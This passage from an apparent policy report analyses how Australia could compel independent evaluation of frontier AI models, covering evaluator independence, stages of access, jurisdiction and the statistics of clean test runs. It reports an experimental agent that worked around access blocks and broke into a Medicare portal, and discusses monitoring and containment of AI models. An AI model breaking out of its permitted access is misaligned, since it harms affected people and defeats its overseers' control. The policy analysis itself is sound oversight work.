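Australia could accept foreign test results for AI models. It already does something similar with medicines. The Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), which approves medicines for sale, can rely on assessments by comparable overseas regulators if the manufacturer provides the full assessment reports, but the TGA still makes its own decision.

Countries can also test models jointly. In late 2024, AISI and its American counterpart tested a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 together before release. Australia could send a few specialists to work on tests like these, and they would bring back the results and the skills they had learned.

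Australia could instead test only what others leave out. In an essay for the network, the French institute advises evaluators with few resources to ask first what decision a test will inform and which results would change it. For Australia, that might mean testing whether agents stay within the limits of its government portals, or whether a model's safeguards work in Aboriginal languages. Singapore's institute has written about testing whole systems as people use them, which would suit products that Australian agencies buy.

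| Option | Confidentiality | Different national priorities | US opposition to binding rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept foreign results | A summary without the evidence behind it would be hard to act on | CAISI looks for threats to the US and may never test against Australian systems | Developers face little extra work, but the White House could stop the sharing |
| Test jointly | Australian staff could see the raw results if they accepted the host's secrecy terms | Australia could add some tasks of its own | Australia would lose access whenever its host did |
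| Test what others leave out | Testing a public model involves few secrets, but Australia would have to know what others had covered | Australia chooses every test | Little reason to object after release, and much more before it |

The third option looks most attractive for a small institute, but Australia cannot find the gaps in foreign testing without knowing what the foreign institutes did. Canada's institute recommends that evaluators be as open as possible about their aims and methods while withholding dangerous details, such as working jailbreaks. It would help Australia a great deal if AISI and CAISI followed that advice, even if they only listed the threats they had tested for.

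A bill could deal with part of the confidentiality problem by requiring developers to give the Australian regulator any evaluation report they have received from a foreign institute, much as drug companies supply overseas assessments to the TGA. AISI would not have to break a promise, because the company would be disclosing information about its own model. The rule would not cover findings that CAISI had classified or never put in writing, and developers might ask for fewer written reports in response. It would still give Australia much of the benefit of foreign testing at very little cost.

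The medicines example also shows why the voluntary route probably needs a legal power behind it. Drug companies agree to share their overseas assessments because they cannot sell a medicine in Australia without approval. An AI company has no comparable reason to share an unfavourable report on its model. If the regulator could order its own evaluation whenever a company withheld overseas results, sharing them would usually be the easier choice.

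## Who would run the evaluations in Australia

The Australian Institute would advise the regulator, but by early December the government had not named anyone to carry out the evaluations the regulator could order.

### The Australian Institute today

The Australian Institute is the obvious candidate to run the evaluations, but its budget is small. It has A$29.9 million over four years, including A$3.5 million in 2025–26, according to Dudley-Nicholson's *AI on a budget*, a report on a Senate hearing. That leaves about A$8.8 million for each of the other three years. The UK's AISI gets A$120 million a year, about four times Australia's four-year total. Population explains only a little of this gap, since the UK has two and a half times as many people. Canada's institute is closer in funding, with A$50 million over five years.

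If each specialist cost A$250,000 a year with overheads, A$8.8 million would pay for about 35 people, leaving nothing for computers. Only some of them would test frontier models. In *AI Safety Forum*, a July 2026 speech, Charlton gave the Institute three goals: testing models and applications, helping regulators and agencies respond to risks, and shaping international governance. The ADM+S Centre, a university research centre that studies automated decision-making, reports that the Institute's head also plans to work on harms that Australians, particularly the most vulnerable, already face. If a third of the money went to frontier testing, the team might have a dozen people.

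Fraser, a law researcher at Queensland University of Technology, called AI "eye-wateringly expensive to develop and test" in *Australia just outlined more 'AI safety' priorities* (2026) and judged the budget too small for everything the government expects of the Institute. Fraser is probably right about the total cost, but running a test can be a small part of it. AISI's ten attempts at The Last Ones used at most a billion tokens, which would cost at most US$20,000 at an illustrative price of US$20 per million tokens, and developers often give evaluators free use of their models. Most of the expense is paying people to build the test network, keep it secure and review what the model did.

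The Institute does have people with relevant experience. Its general manager, Kate Conroy, has a doctorate in philosophy, leads the air force's work on responsible AI as a reservist, and was chief scientist of a defence research centre for autonomous systems, according to a biography from ASPI, a Canberra think tank on defence and security. That background suits judging whether a developer's safety argument is sound. Charlton named Paul Salmon as the Institute's research lead for safety science, and said other staff had worked at AISI and Google DeepMind.

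The Institute's published work shows little about how well it can test a frontier model. Charlton said it had begun testing such models, with technical partners, in its first month. But its first publication, in August, was a study that the industry department had commissioned from the Gradient Institute, an Australian research body. According to GovTech Review's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents* (2026), the study offers a framework for managing risks when AI agents from different organisations interact. CSIRO leads another project, with help from the Institute and British partners, on how people can oversee and check very capable AI systems. Neither project involves the kind of work AISI did on Mythos Preview.

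In May 2026 Australia signed agreements with the British and Canadian institutes. Charlton said these would give the Australian Institute access to shared testing methods, expertise and intelligence about risks. A team of a dozen could do much more with borrowed British test networks than if it had to build its own. The agreements do not require developers to provide models for testing.

The Institute is also part of the industry department, whose minister wants more AI investment in Australia. At the Senate hearing, Ayres pointed out that the British and Canadian institutes are in departments too, and said he had "no apprehensions" about getting frank advice. AISI's published results suggest that a team inside a department can be candid about a model. But a general manager in an Australian department normally runs one branch, several levels below the department's head. An unwelcome finding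 about a company planning a large data centre would have to pass several people with other priorities before it reached the minister.

The Institute could ask for more money in response to the rapid review's request that it consider what capacity it needs. Chaney (2026), a member of parliament, argued in *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* for A$100 million a year, which would bring Australia close to British spending. That is about one dollar in every 7,350 of the A$735 billion federal budget. The money would pay for staff and computers, but Fraser also wanted the Institute to be more independent of the department, which the money would not achieve.

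### Four possible arrangements

The government could give the testing to the Institute, the regulator, outside evaluators or experts stationed inside the companies. It has not published terms for any of these, so the table shows how each would probably work.

| Who tests | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | Who sees the results | Main conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Australian Institute | Taxpayers | The regulator asks for a test and the Institute assigns its own staff | The Institute, the regulator and the developer | The Institute's department also wants the companies to invest in Australia |
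| The regulator's own staff | Taxpayers, or developers through a levy | The regulator | The regulator and the developer, and a court if there is a case | The people who accuse a company also produce the evidence |
| Accredited private or non-profit evaluators | Developers, directly or through a levy | The developer or the regulator, depending on the bill | The developer, and the regulator if the bill requires it | An evaluator that wants more work has reason to please whoever chooses it |
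| Experts inside the companies | Taxpayers, or developers through a levy | The government, on the joint committee's plan | The government gets safety findings and reports of incidents | The experts may come to think like the colleagues they sit beside |

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries. For AI, they recommended that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical tests that need deep access to a model, because the information is sensitive and developers' claims are costly to check. Private auditors could run black-box tests and review a company's security and management, under public supervision. They thought a large jurisdiction such as the EU might need hundreds of public employees for this. Australia could manage with far fewer if it relied on foreign results for most models, but a dozen would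 probably be too few.

The Institute would be the natural choice for tests that involve government secrets, and the Australian Signals Directorate could help test hacking ability. The joint committee's final report supports giving the Directorate early access to frontier models. Justin Allen of the security company Huntress called this "a smart move" in comments to Dynamic Business, but warned that the head start "only counts if it reaches the businesses being attacked". The Directorate has its own conflict of interest, because it defends Australian networks and also breaks into foreign ones. Its stated policy is normally to tell the maker when it finds an unknown software flaw, but it keeps some flaws secret for intelligence work. It might be similarly tempted to keep quiet about a model that was unusually good at finding them.

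A regulator with its own laboratory would avoid a handover between two bodies, and its officials could explain to a court exactly how they got their evidence. The TGA tests medicines in its own laboratories. But the new regulator does not exist yet, and it would have to compete with the Institute for the same few specialists. It would do better to start with a small technical team that can commission an evaluation, read the result and notice what is missing.

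### Who should pay a private evaluator

Australian companies choose and pay their financial auditors, but company law limits how they can use that power. Shareholders formally appoint a public company's auditor, usually on the directors' recommendation. Directors who dislike a draft report cannot replace the auditor themselves, because removing one takes a shareholders' vote with two months' notice. The corporate regulator, ASIC, registers auditors. An auditor who suspects a significant breach of the law has to tell ASIC within 28 days. The partner in charge of a listed company's audit normally has to step aside after five years.

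Parliament added the five-year limit in 2004, after the insurer HIH collapsed with losses in the billions of dollars. Arthur Andersen audited HIH, and three former Andersen partners had sat on HIH's board.

AI evaluators have nothing like this protection. A developer can decline to invite an evaluator back without giving a reason, and OpenAI could have blocked some of METR's conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol. Evaluators also don't have an auditor's duties, so one that found something alarming in a model would generally not have to tell any Australian authority. The bill could close both gaps fairly easily by barring developers from dropping an evaluator midway through the work and setting a deadline for evaluators to report serious findings to the regulator.

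Those rules would still let the company choose who examines it. An experiment in Gujarat, India, shows how much that choice can matter. Factories there hired their own pollution auditors, who regularly reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figures were higher. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied 473 factories over two years. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report an illegal reading as legal. The factories they audited then cut their pollution, presumably because they expected someone to notice it.

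Australia could copy most of this. Developers would pay a levy, so the government would not need a large new budget. The regulator would use the levy to pay evaluators at a set rate, and would decide who tests which model. The Institute would repeat a sample of the tests. METR, which refuses payment from developers, could decide whether to accept money from a levy.

The comparison with Gujarat has limits. A pollution inspector can measure a chimney's emissions with an instrument, but two honest teams can get quite different results from the same AI model, so a mismatch in a repeated test would not prove that anyone had been lenient. There are also very few evaluators, and some already work for the developers. Irregular built the cyber exercises in which Claude models attacked real organisations, so it would be an awkward choice to test Anthropic. If there were five qualified evaluators and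 two had conflicts of interest, assigning one at random would not add much.

Accreditation could help enlarge the pool of evaluators. NATA, Australia's main accreditation body for laboratories, already checks the competence of labs that test blood or concrete. A similar scheme for AI could start by checking an evaluator's security, staff and business ties. After the break-ins of July 2026, the first requirement should be proof that the evaluator can contain a model. Accrediting particular test methods would be premature, since a method can go out of date within months.

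Customers and politicians would also need to know how thorough an evaluation was. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels", from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous checking that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. If the Australian regulator had to state each evaluation's level, a developer could not present three days of remote testing as a full inspection.

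Large consultancies would probably want accreditation too, and many of them sell advice to technology companies. In 2023 Australians learned that a PwC partner had shared confidential government plans for tax law with colleagues, who used them to seek business from multinational companies. Evaluators should not be able to sell developers advice on passing the evaluators' own tests, and the bill could forbid an evaluator from doing any other paid work for a developer for a few years before and after evaluating its models.

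### Experts inside the companies

Under the joint committee's October letter, as Xinhua reported it, the government would choose the experts and place them in the companies. This matters because a company can put pressure on evaluators it employs. Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, American aviation officials had let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification on the government's behalf. These employees knew the aircraft extremely well, but Boeing paid their salaries and decided their promotions. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of them reported possible "undue pressure".

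Australia already has a better arrangement in its export meatworks, where the agriculture department stations its own vets. The department recovers the cost from the industry, but a meatworks cannot pick a lenient vet or dismiss a strict one. A levy on AI developers could fund government experts in the same way, though the experts would have to rotate between companies every year or two so that they did not grow too attached to one.

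Distance is a bigger problem. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, and posting a few Australians there would use up a noticeable part of A$8.8 million a year. They could also suddenly lose their access. The American export controls of June 2026 would have shut out even an Australian official working in Anthropic's office, though not evaluators who are American citizens. Australia might therefore get more from a right to see the reports of evaluators already inside a company than from sending its own.

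Short visits would be more realistic than permanent postings. An Australian evaluator who spent two weeks in a developer's offices during a test could interview engineers, watch the monitoring work and ask about anything odd. The evaluator would learn less than in a permanent posting, but one team could cover several companies in a year.

### When employees talk to evaluators

Interviews are only useful if employees feel able to answer honestly. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. One of the disputes that followed was about contact with an outside evaluator.

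The Associated Press (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reported both sides' accounts of the dismissals. OpenAI said there had been a "breach of trust" and that an investigation had found the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's account of the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety.

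These accounts do not show who was right, because that depends on what the researchers passed on and what they had permission to share. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in controlling its secrets, and an employee could give an evaluator far more than the company had agreed to. But the effect on other employees may be similar either way. An engineer who has seen three colleagues lose their jobs, and who does not know exactly what employees may share, will be inclined to say less to METR or to ask a lawyer first.

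The British Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed whistleblower protection as one of ten gaps it found in the UK's arrangements. Australian company law already protects employees who report misconduct to their company's auditor, and Parliament could extend this protection to employees who report to AI evaluators. California's SB 53 protects some employees of AI developers who report serious dangers to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to responsible people inside the company. It does not list private evaluators such as METR among those recipients.

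An Australian whistleblower law might be of little use to an employee in San Francisco, who would probably have to go to a Californian court to get their job back. But the bill could make it a breach of the evaluation duty for a company to punish an employee for answering an evaluator's questions honestly. The regulator could then seek an Australian penalty against the company, wherever the employee lived.

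A few rules would prevent many disputes. Before an evaluation starts, the developer and the evaluator could agree in writing on which subjects employees may discuss and which documents they may show. The evaluator could choose whom to interview and speak to them without a manager or company lawyer present. The agreement would also protect the developer, because an employee who handed over something it didn't cover could not claim to have been helping with the evaluation.

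### Trusted partner or enforcer

Over time, the government has described a less regulatory role for the Institute. In November 2025, Ayres and Charlton promised that it would have the "capability to ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law". A month later, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources wrote in the National AI Plan that the Institute would give "independent advice" to existing regulators, which would handle enforcement. By July 2026, Charlton described the Institute as working closely with regulators "without being a regulator itself". The November 2026 plan for a separate regulator is consistent with that description, but the two bodies would still have to decide what information the Institute passes to the regulator.

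The best argument for keeping testers separate from enforcement is that people tell them more when they don't enforce the rules, as the FAA learned from its pilots. Australia also separates the two jobs in aviation, where the Australian Transport Safety Bureau investigates accidents and the Civil Aviation Safety Authority enforces the rules. The Bureau's reports are not admissible in civil or criminal trials, so a mechanic can admit a mistake to its investigators without their report being used as evidence at trial.

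But a tester can also value a company's trust too highly. If the Institute relied on developers to volunteer information, it would have a reason to describe bad results gently, perhaps without noticing. A developer could also disclose every embarrassing problem to the Institute in confidence to stop the regulator from using the information. Air accident investigators have an easier position because the crash is already public. With an AI model, the tester may be the only outsider who knows that anything is wrong, so if the Institute kept the finding to itself, the regulator would have nothing to act on.

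Separate bodies still seem the better choice for Australia, provided the bill treats test results differently from interviews with employees. The Institute should have to give the regulator its full test results, along with any sign of serious and immediate danger. Statements that employees volunteer in interviews could have the kind of protection that Australia already gives companies that report cyber incidents. The regulator could use those statements to decide where to look, then demand the records under its own powers, but it could not use the statements to penalise the company.

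The Institute would also need protection from its minister. It is a branch of the industry department, so it has no legal independence, and a future government could cut its budget or delay an awkward report without asking Parliament. The bill could make it a separate statutory body, protect its head from easy dismissal by the minister, and give it a right to publish its findings once it has removed dangerous details.

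## At what stage access would have to be given

Even a well-staffed, independent evaluator can get access too late. The November announcement neither requires nor rules out pre-deployment access, meaning access before a model reaches the public or customers, because the duty to "allow independent evaluation of their models" does not specify a stage.

### What the wording permits

On the narrowest reading, a company would comply by letting outsiders test the products it already sells. Developers' terms of service commonly forbid customers from trying to bypass a model's safeguards, so a company could lift that ban for approved researchers and claim that it now allows evaluation. A more demanding reading would let evaluators test each new model before launch, as AISI often does in Britain. The broadest reading would let the regulator ask for any model at any time, including one that only the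 company's own staff use.

The words "their models" favour the broadest reading, since a model belongs to its developer long before anyone can buy it. The duties also apply to companies rather than products, as EconoTimes describes them as falling on frontier companies "seeking to operate in the country". Taken literally, a company that sold a single chatbot in Australia would have to allow evaluation of every model it had built. But a press release is weak evidence for so broad a reading, and developers will presumably lobby for a narrower one.

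The first duty can support either side. A developer's lawyer could argue that the government covered every stage when it wanted to, for security controls, and chose not to for evaluation. White reproduces this difference. The regulator could reply that nobody can check the controls on a model in training without seeing them work. The regulator's argument is better policy, but courts usually give some weight to a difference in wording between neighbouring provisions, so the bill should specify at what stage access must be given.

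The regulator might be able to check the first duty without using the third. Australian regulators often have monitoring powers to enter premises and inspect records, though these would not help much with a training run in Texas. Much also depends on what "security controls" means. If it covers only protection against theft of the model, a developer could comply even if its own agent broke into a Medicare portal.

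### Five moments for access

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, outlines the precautions the company says it takes at three stages. During research, it contains models in sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments. During internal deployment, it tests whether a model behaves as intended and monitors it closely. During external deployment, it guards against misuse and misbehaviour at scale. A legal right of access could begin at any of these stages, or when the developer later changes the model.

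Developers save versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and an evaluator could test some of them. The evaluator could also examine the training environment, including whether an agent practising a task has an open internet connection and whether anyone would notice if it misused the connection. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks are "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself", though the institute says it is not seeking to mandate requirements. Amodei goes further and wants governments to be able to block a training run, which would be hard to do sensibly without access to it. The experts that the joint committee wanted to place inside companies could also have watched training.

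Testing a model during training need not delay the company much. The burden falls mainly on the evaluator, who would need to keep people available for months. A half-trained model may also behave quite differently from the finished one. An Australian team of a dozen could not do this for every developer.

**Before internal deployment.** A company deploys a model internally when it uses the model for its own work, such as writing code or running experiments. The model may then have access to the company's most sensitive systems and be able to introduce faults into its successor. The UK's AISI told the British Prime Minister in a letter of 29 November, which Byrne reproduces in part, that companies "are now using AI to build their next models" and that there was evidence this was speeding up development.

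The most detailed proposal comes from annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong. It would work like this:

1. The developer saves a checkpoint and sends an auditor its hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the model's exact weights. The auditor can later confirm which version the company tested without ever holding the weights.
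2. For a fixed period, initially 10 days and possibly rising to 90, the company may use that checkpoint only for safety testing. It may also go on training it.
3. When the period ends, staff can start using the checkpoint for other work.

The rule would apply once any checkpoint was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. The auditor could allow early use in an emergency. Because training continues during each wait, the delays do not accumulate. Under a 10-day wait, a company that produced a better checkpoint every month would start using each one 10 days after producing it. A 90-day wait would be much more disruptive because developers release models every few months, and it might leave staff working with a model a whole generation behind the newest.

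The developer does the testing under this plan, so Australia would have to add an outside evaluator. Amodei recommends a wait of similar length, 60 to 90 days, but only for models that help build their successors.

**Before release**, evaluators can find out what customers, including criminals, could do with a model and whether its safeguards hold. This is also the last chance to prevent harm from a model whose weights the developer plans to publish. The time allowed for testing has ranged from the few days AISI had with some models to the 30 days in the American framework. Information Age's *'Matter of urgency': Govt wants frontier AI training in Australia* (2026) reports that Abigail Bradshaw, the head of the Australian Signals Directorate, suggested to the joint committee in September that the government could force companies to provide early access for testing. The British committee wants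 developers to produce evidence of safety before release. By then, though, the company's own staff may have been using the model for months.

Testing after release does not delay the launch, and the evaluator sees the product as people use it. Anyone with an account can already do some of this testing, so a legal right would be useful mainly for deeper access, such as to a version of the model without refusals. The EU's power to compel access is firmest at this stage. However, evaluators may find a serious flaw only after someone has exploited it.

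Evaluators would need access again after major updates. Further training, better tools or more computing time can make a model considerably more capable without a change of name, as AISI saw within weeks with Mythos Preview. An evaluator that kept its tests ready could repeat them in days. Charnock and colleagues would match the depth of access to the size of the change. This is sensible, but the developer normally knows first how big a change is and has a reason to call it small. The standards could instead name some events that always count as major, such as a large jump on agreed tests or giving an agent internet access it did not have before.

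### The Medicare agent as a test case

The agent in the Medicare breach ran on an experimental internal model, so a right of access would have applied to it at only some of the five moments.

| Access required | Would it have covered the agent? | What an evaluator might have found |
|---|---|---|
| During training | Yes | An agent with a route to the internet, and monitoring that would not stop it in time |
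| Before internal deployment | Only if "deployment" includes training and evaluation | A tendency to work around access blocks, if the tests gave it an opportunity |
| Before release | Not unless OpenAI planned to release that model | Perhaps a similar tendency in a related model, months later |
| After release | No | Nothing about this model |
| After major updates | Only if the duty covers changes to unreleased models | Which of the usual safeguards OpenAI had left off |

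A duty to allow testing only before release would therefore not have covered the agent, and even a rule about internal use might not have. The wait in annawang's proposal exempts safety testing and further training, and OpenAI was using its model for training and evaluation. Under OpenAI's three stages, the agent would probably also fall in the research stage, where the company relies more on containing a model than on testing it first.

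The exemption is reasonable in principle, since nobody can test a model without running it. The bill could make the exemption depend on containment. A developer could train and test a new model freely while it was sealed off from the internet, but would have to give evaluators access before connecting it to anything outside the company.

Access would not have guaranteed that an evaluator caught the break-in, which OpenAI found among billions of runs. If an agent did something similar once in 10,000 runs, an evaluator who watched 1,000 runs would have about a 10% chance of seeing it. Checking the controls looks more promising, because an evaluator needs only one visit to learn that nobody is watching the agents' internet traffic live.

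### Models that never leave the company

The capability gap between the models companies use internally and the ones they sell may be growing. Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen sources for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report of 24 November. According to these sources, Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and many employees no longer believe the strongest can be safely released. The sources also said that people inside the companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and that some think the companies should stop training new ones.

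The sources are anonymous, and employees who talk to a reporter may be more worried than their colleagues. But public events support the claim that unreleased models are very capable. An Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open since 1859, and unreleased models took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

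If the Australian duty began only at release, it would miss the models that most need testing. A company that withheld a model because it judged it too dangerous to sell would avoid outside evaluation. Withholding the model may well be the responsible choice, but the company would still be using it, perhaps to write the code that monitors its other models.

"Release" could also become hard to define. According to Mills, some of those who want frontier models to stay inside the companies would let outsiders benefit through products for business, science or mathematics. A company might sell a drug design or software that its best model had produced, without giving customers access to the model itself. The bill would have to specify whether that counts as release.

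In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, a brief for the Brennan Center for Justice in New York, Toh (2026) argues that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models "behind closed doors" as well as public releases. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee treated the lack of controls on internal deployment, training and containment as a gap in British law separate from the lack of safety evidence before release. California has made a modest start with SB 53, which requires large developers to send a state agency summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

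There is a reasonable case against going further, since internal models contain a developer's most valuable secrets and Australia has no obvious interest in a model that runs only in a San Francisco office. The Medicare breach showed that such a model can reach an Australian server, but one intrusion, whose effect on privacy Albanese called minor, would hardly justify permanent access to everything a company builds.

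A duty to notify would be a proportionate middle course. The developer would have to tell the regulator when it began using a model substantially more capable than the last one outsiders had tested, or connected such a model to the internet. The regulator could then ask for an evaluation, ask whether AISI or CAISI had done one, or do nothing. Most notices would not delay the company. That would also suit the government, which wants AI investment. Albanese and colleagues said in July that no government could "press pause" on the technology.

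### Whether Australian law can reach the developers

American companies train nearly all the models in question outside Australia, but Australian law often applies to foreign companies that do business in the country. Valve, the American company behind the Steam video game store, had no offices or staff in Australia, but it had servers there and sold games to more than two million Australian accounts. The Federal Court found in 2016 that Valve carried on business in Australia, and fined it A$3 million for misleading customers about refunds. A developer with paying Australian subscribers would find it hard to argue that it does not operate there.

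Stark (2026), in *Australian government set to hold big AI responsible*, compares the AI plan with Australia's policy on social media. Since December 2025 the large platforms, almost all of them foreign, have had to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts or face penalties of up to A$49.5 million. They objected, but within weeks they had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. This is encouraging, but the comparison is limited because a platform can close accounts in Australia without changing its service elsewhere, while an unreleased model in California has no separate Australian version to give an evaluator.

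Two disputes between X, formerly Twitter, and Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, are closer to the problem. In 2024 the commissioner ordered X to remove posts showing the stabbing of a bishop in a Sydney church. X blocked them in Australia, but users there could still see them by disguising their location. The Federal Court declined to extend a temporary order to hide the posts worldwide, partly because of its effect on people in other countries, and the commissioner dropped the case. In the other dispute, the commissioner fined the company A$610,500 for failing to properly answer a formal notice asking how it dealt with child sexual exploitation material. X argued that the notice had gone to Twitter Inc., which no longer existed after a merger, but lost in 2024 and again on appeal in 2025.

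A demand to evaluate a model looks more like the notice than the removal order, because it would give an Australian regulator information and change nothing for users abroad. An order for an American company to stop using a model internally would be much closer to the removal order, which the court refused to extend. Australia therefore has a better legal basis for requiring access at the early stages than for acting on what evaluators find at those stages.

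American courts generally do not enforce other countries' fines, so the regulator might win in an Australian court and still be unable to collect in the United States. It could collect from a company with money or property in Australia. Otherwise, payment would depend on the company wanting something from Australia.

### What Australia can offer or withhold

A company that broke the rules could lose the right to sell in Australia. A large developer could afford that loss, though it would be unwelcome, and could itself threaten to withdraw first. According to a headline beside iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*, Google had warned that a new Australian internet safety bill could cut off under-18s from Gmail. Such warnings are partly a negotiating tactic, but ministers would have to take one seriously if hospitals and banks depended on the company's model.

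**Data centres and training.** Officials were considering this source of leverage before the public knew of the Medicare breach. At the joint committee's hearing on 18 September, Cameron Gifford of the Prime Minister's department said the government wanted "access and influence" with companies that trained their AI in Australia, Information Age reported. Bradshaw told the same hearing that the Directorate was learning of misbehaving agents largely from the media and voluntary conversations. Services Australia had reported the portal's weakness to part of Bradshaw's agency three days earlier.

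Training in Australia would give the regulator a building to visit and assets to pursue. It would also make it easier to get access during training, which is otherwise the hardest of the five moments for a distant country to secure. Access for evaluators could be one of the conditions the joint committee wants to attach to local training. It would sit alongside the national standards on energy and water use that the committee wants for data centres, according to Telecompaper.

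The government does not have this leverage yet, however. An official from the Attorney-General's Department told the September hearing that copyright law was frontier companies' "key concern", since it stops them from training on Australian content in Australia. The government would probably have to change that law before it had much to bargain with, and Australian writers and musicians would bear part of the cost.

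The government could refuse to buy from a developer that did not give evaluators early access. It could do this before the bill passed and make the terms as detailed as it liked. A condition that applied equally to every supplier would also be easier to defend under trade agreements than a preference for local firms. But some Australian technology companies want the government to buy less from the American developers. *'Get serious' on sovereign AI, tech leaders urge Canberra* (Hendry, 2026) reports that they urged it to buy from local companies even if that meant bypassing free trade agreements. The government would lose influence over OpenAI and Anthropic if it stopped buying from them.

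Defence might be the most persuasive buyer. Its chief AI officer, Chris Crozier, told the September hearing that Defence could not work with technology based offshore, "where someone can have a bad day and turn it off". A company that wanted defence work would have to put its models and computers in Australia, where the regulator could reach them more easily.

None of these levers is strong alone, but together they would probably be enough to get access from a company that already cooperates with AISI and sees Australia as a useful market, particularly if the regulator asked for little more than the company had already given the British.

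### Companies that stay away

A developer that disliked the duty could delay a model's release in Australia or never offer it there. Meta did something like this in Europe in 2024, when its Llama 3.2 licence barred people and companies based in the EU from using the versions that could interpret images. Meta blamed uncertainty about European rules.

Whether Australia could require evaluation of a model withheld from its market depends on the bill's wording. If the duty covered only models "supplied in Australia", a company could avoid evaluation of its most powerful model by not supplying it there. If the duty covered every frontier model of any company operating in Australia, the company would have to give up all its Australian business to escape. The broader duty is better for safety and matches how the government has described the duties so far, but companies would object that Australia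 was regulating products that were not supplied there.

For some harms, a company's withdrawal from Australia is a good result. In 2025 an overseas company that ran "nudify" websites, which turn photographs into fake nude images, blocked Australian visitors after a warning from the eSafety Commissioner. Fewer Australians could then use the service, which was the aim. But if a company withdrew a powerful hacking model from Australia, people abroad could still use it against Australians.

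Open-weight models are the hardest case. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee expects their low cost to speed their adoption worldwide, so that systems from developers outside a country's reach become embedded in its economy. If a developer has no Australian business, publishing model weights on an international website may not count as operating in Australia. Even a ruling that it does might achieve little. In 2023 a tribunal found that Australian privacy law applied to Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company that had collected Australians' photographs from the internet. A year later the privacy commissioner stopped pursuing the company, with no public sign that it had deleted the photographs.

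Once a developer has published a model's weights, evaluators do not need its permission to test the model. Downloading the model gives them deeper access than most American companies allow. However, they get it on the same day as everyone else, so they cannot test it before release, and they may never see the developer's records. The Australian Institute could keep its tests ready and run them within days of any important open-weight release.

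The government also has some influence over the companies that distribute these models. In 2025 Hugging Face changed its terms after the eSafety Commissioner raised concerns that Australians were misusing models on the platform. Account holders must now take steps to reduce the risk that models they upload will be used to make child sexual abuse material. The AI Standards could require large hosting platforms and cloud companies to tell the regulator when a new frontier model appears, and to withhold any model that an evaluator had found exceptionally dangerous. Copies would soon circulate elsewhere, so withholding a model would delay its spread by days or weeks at most.

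## How much an evaluation can tell a regulator

An evaluator with early access to a model, plenty of time and good tests may still find nothing wrong with it. The regulator would find this clean result harder to interpret than a bad one, because showing that a model can do something is much easier than showing that it will not.

### "It can" and "it will not"

One success proves that a model can do something. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes tests on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. The network's design had gone through a security review, and AISI had not planted any way in, so a model had to find its own. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 tests, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The first success would have been enough to show that the model could break into such a network, though the other 11 made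 luck an unlikely explanation.

No number of tests can prove that a model lacks an ability or will never misbehave, because an untried prompt or tool, or more computing time, might produce a different result. In June, METR (2026) tried to find the upper limit of Claude Mythos 5's abilities using 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model completed some that no public model METR had evaluated could complete, and METR could not set a limit without writing harder tasks. METR still thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, a judgement based partly on trends and a little extra information from Anthropic.

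### What a series of clean runs rules out

Tests can limit how often a model misbehaves, even though they cannot show that it never does. Suppose a model has the same chance, p, of misbehaving in every run, and that the runs do not affect one another. The chance that it behaves well in all of n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians look for the value of p at which a clean series would happen only 5% of the time:

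(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small values of p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

By what statisticians call the rule of three, 300 runs without a failure put the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at 3/300, or 1%. If the true rate were higher, 300 runs would all be clean less than 5% of the time. The true rate may be far below 1%, or even zero, but 300 runs cannot show this.

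The cost column below uses the illustrative price of US$2,000 per long attempt at a cyber range like AISI's The Last Ones. Short tests would cost much less.

| Clean runs | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Cost of long runs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | US$200,000 |
| 300 | 1% | US$600,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | US$6 million |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | US$60 million |

The testing in the last row would cost more than the Australian Institute's four-year budget, and a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 might still be too high. At that rate, a company's agents carrying out a million tasks a day would misbehave about 100 times daily. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in among billions of runs. An evaluator would need about three billion clean runs to rule out behaviour that happens once in a billion.

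### Why real use is less predictable

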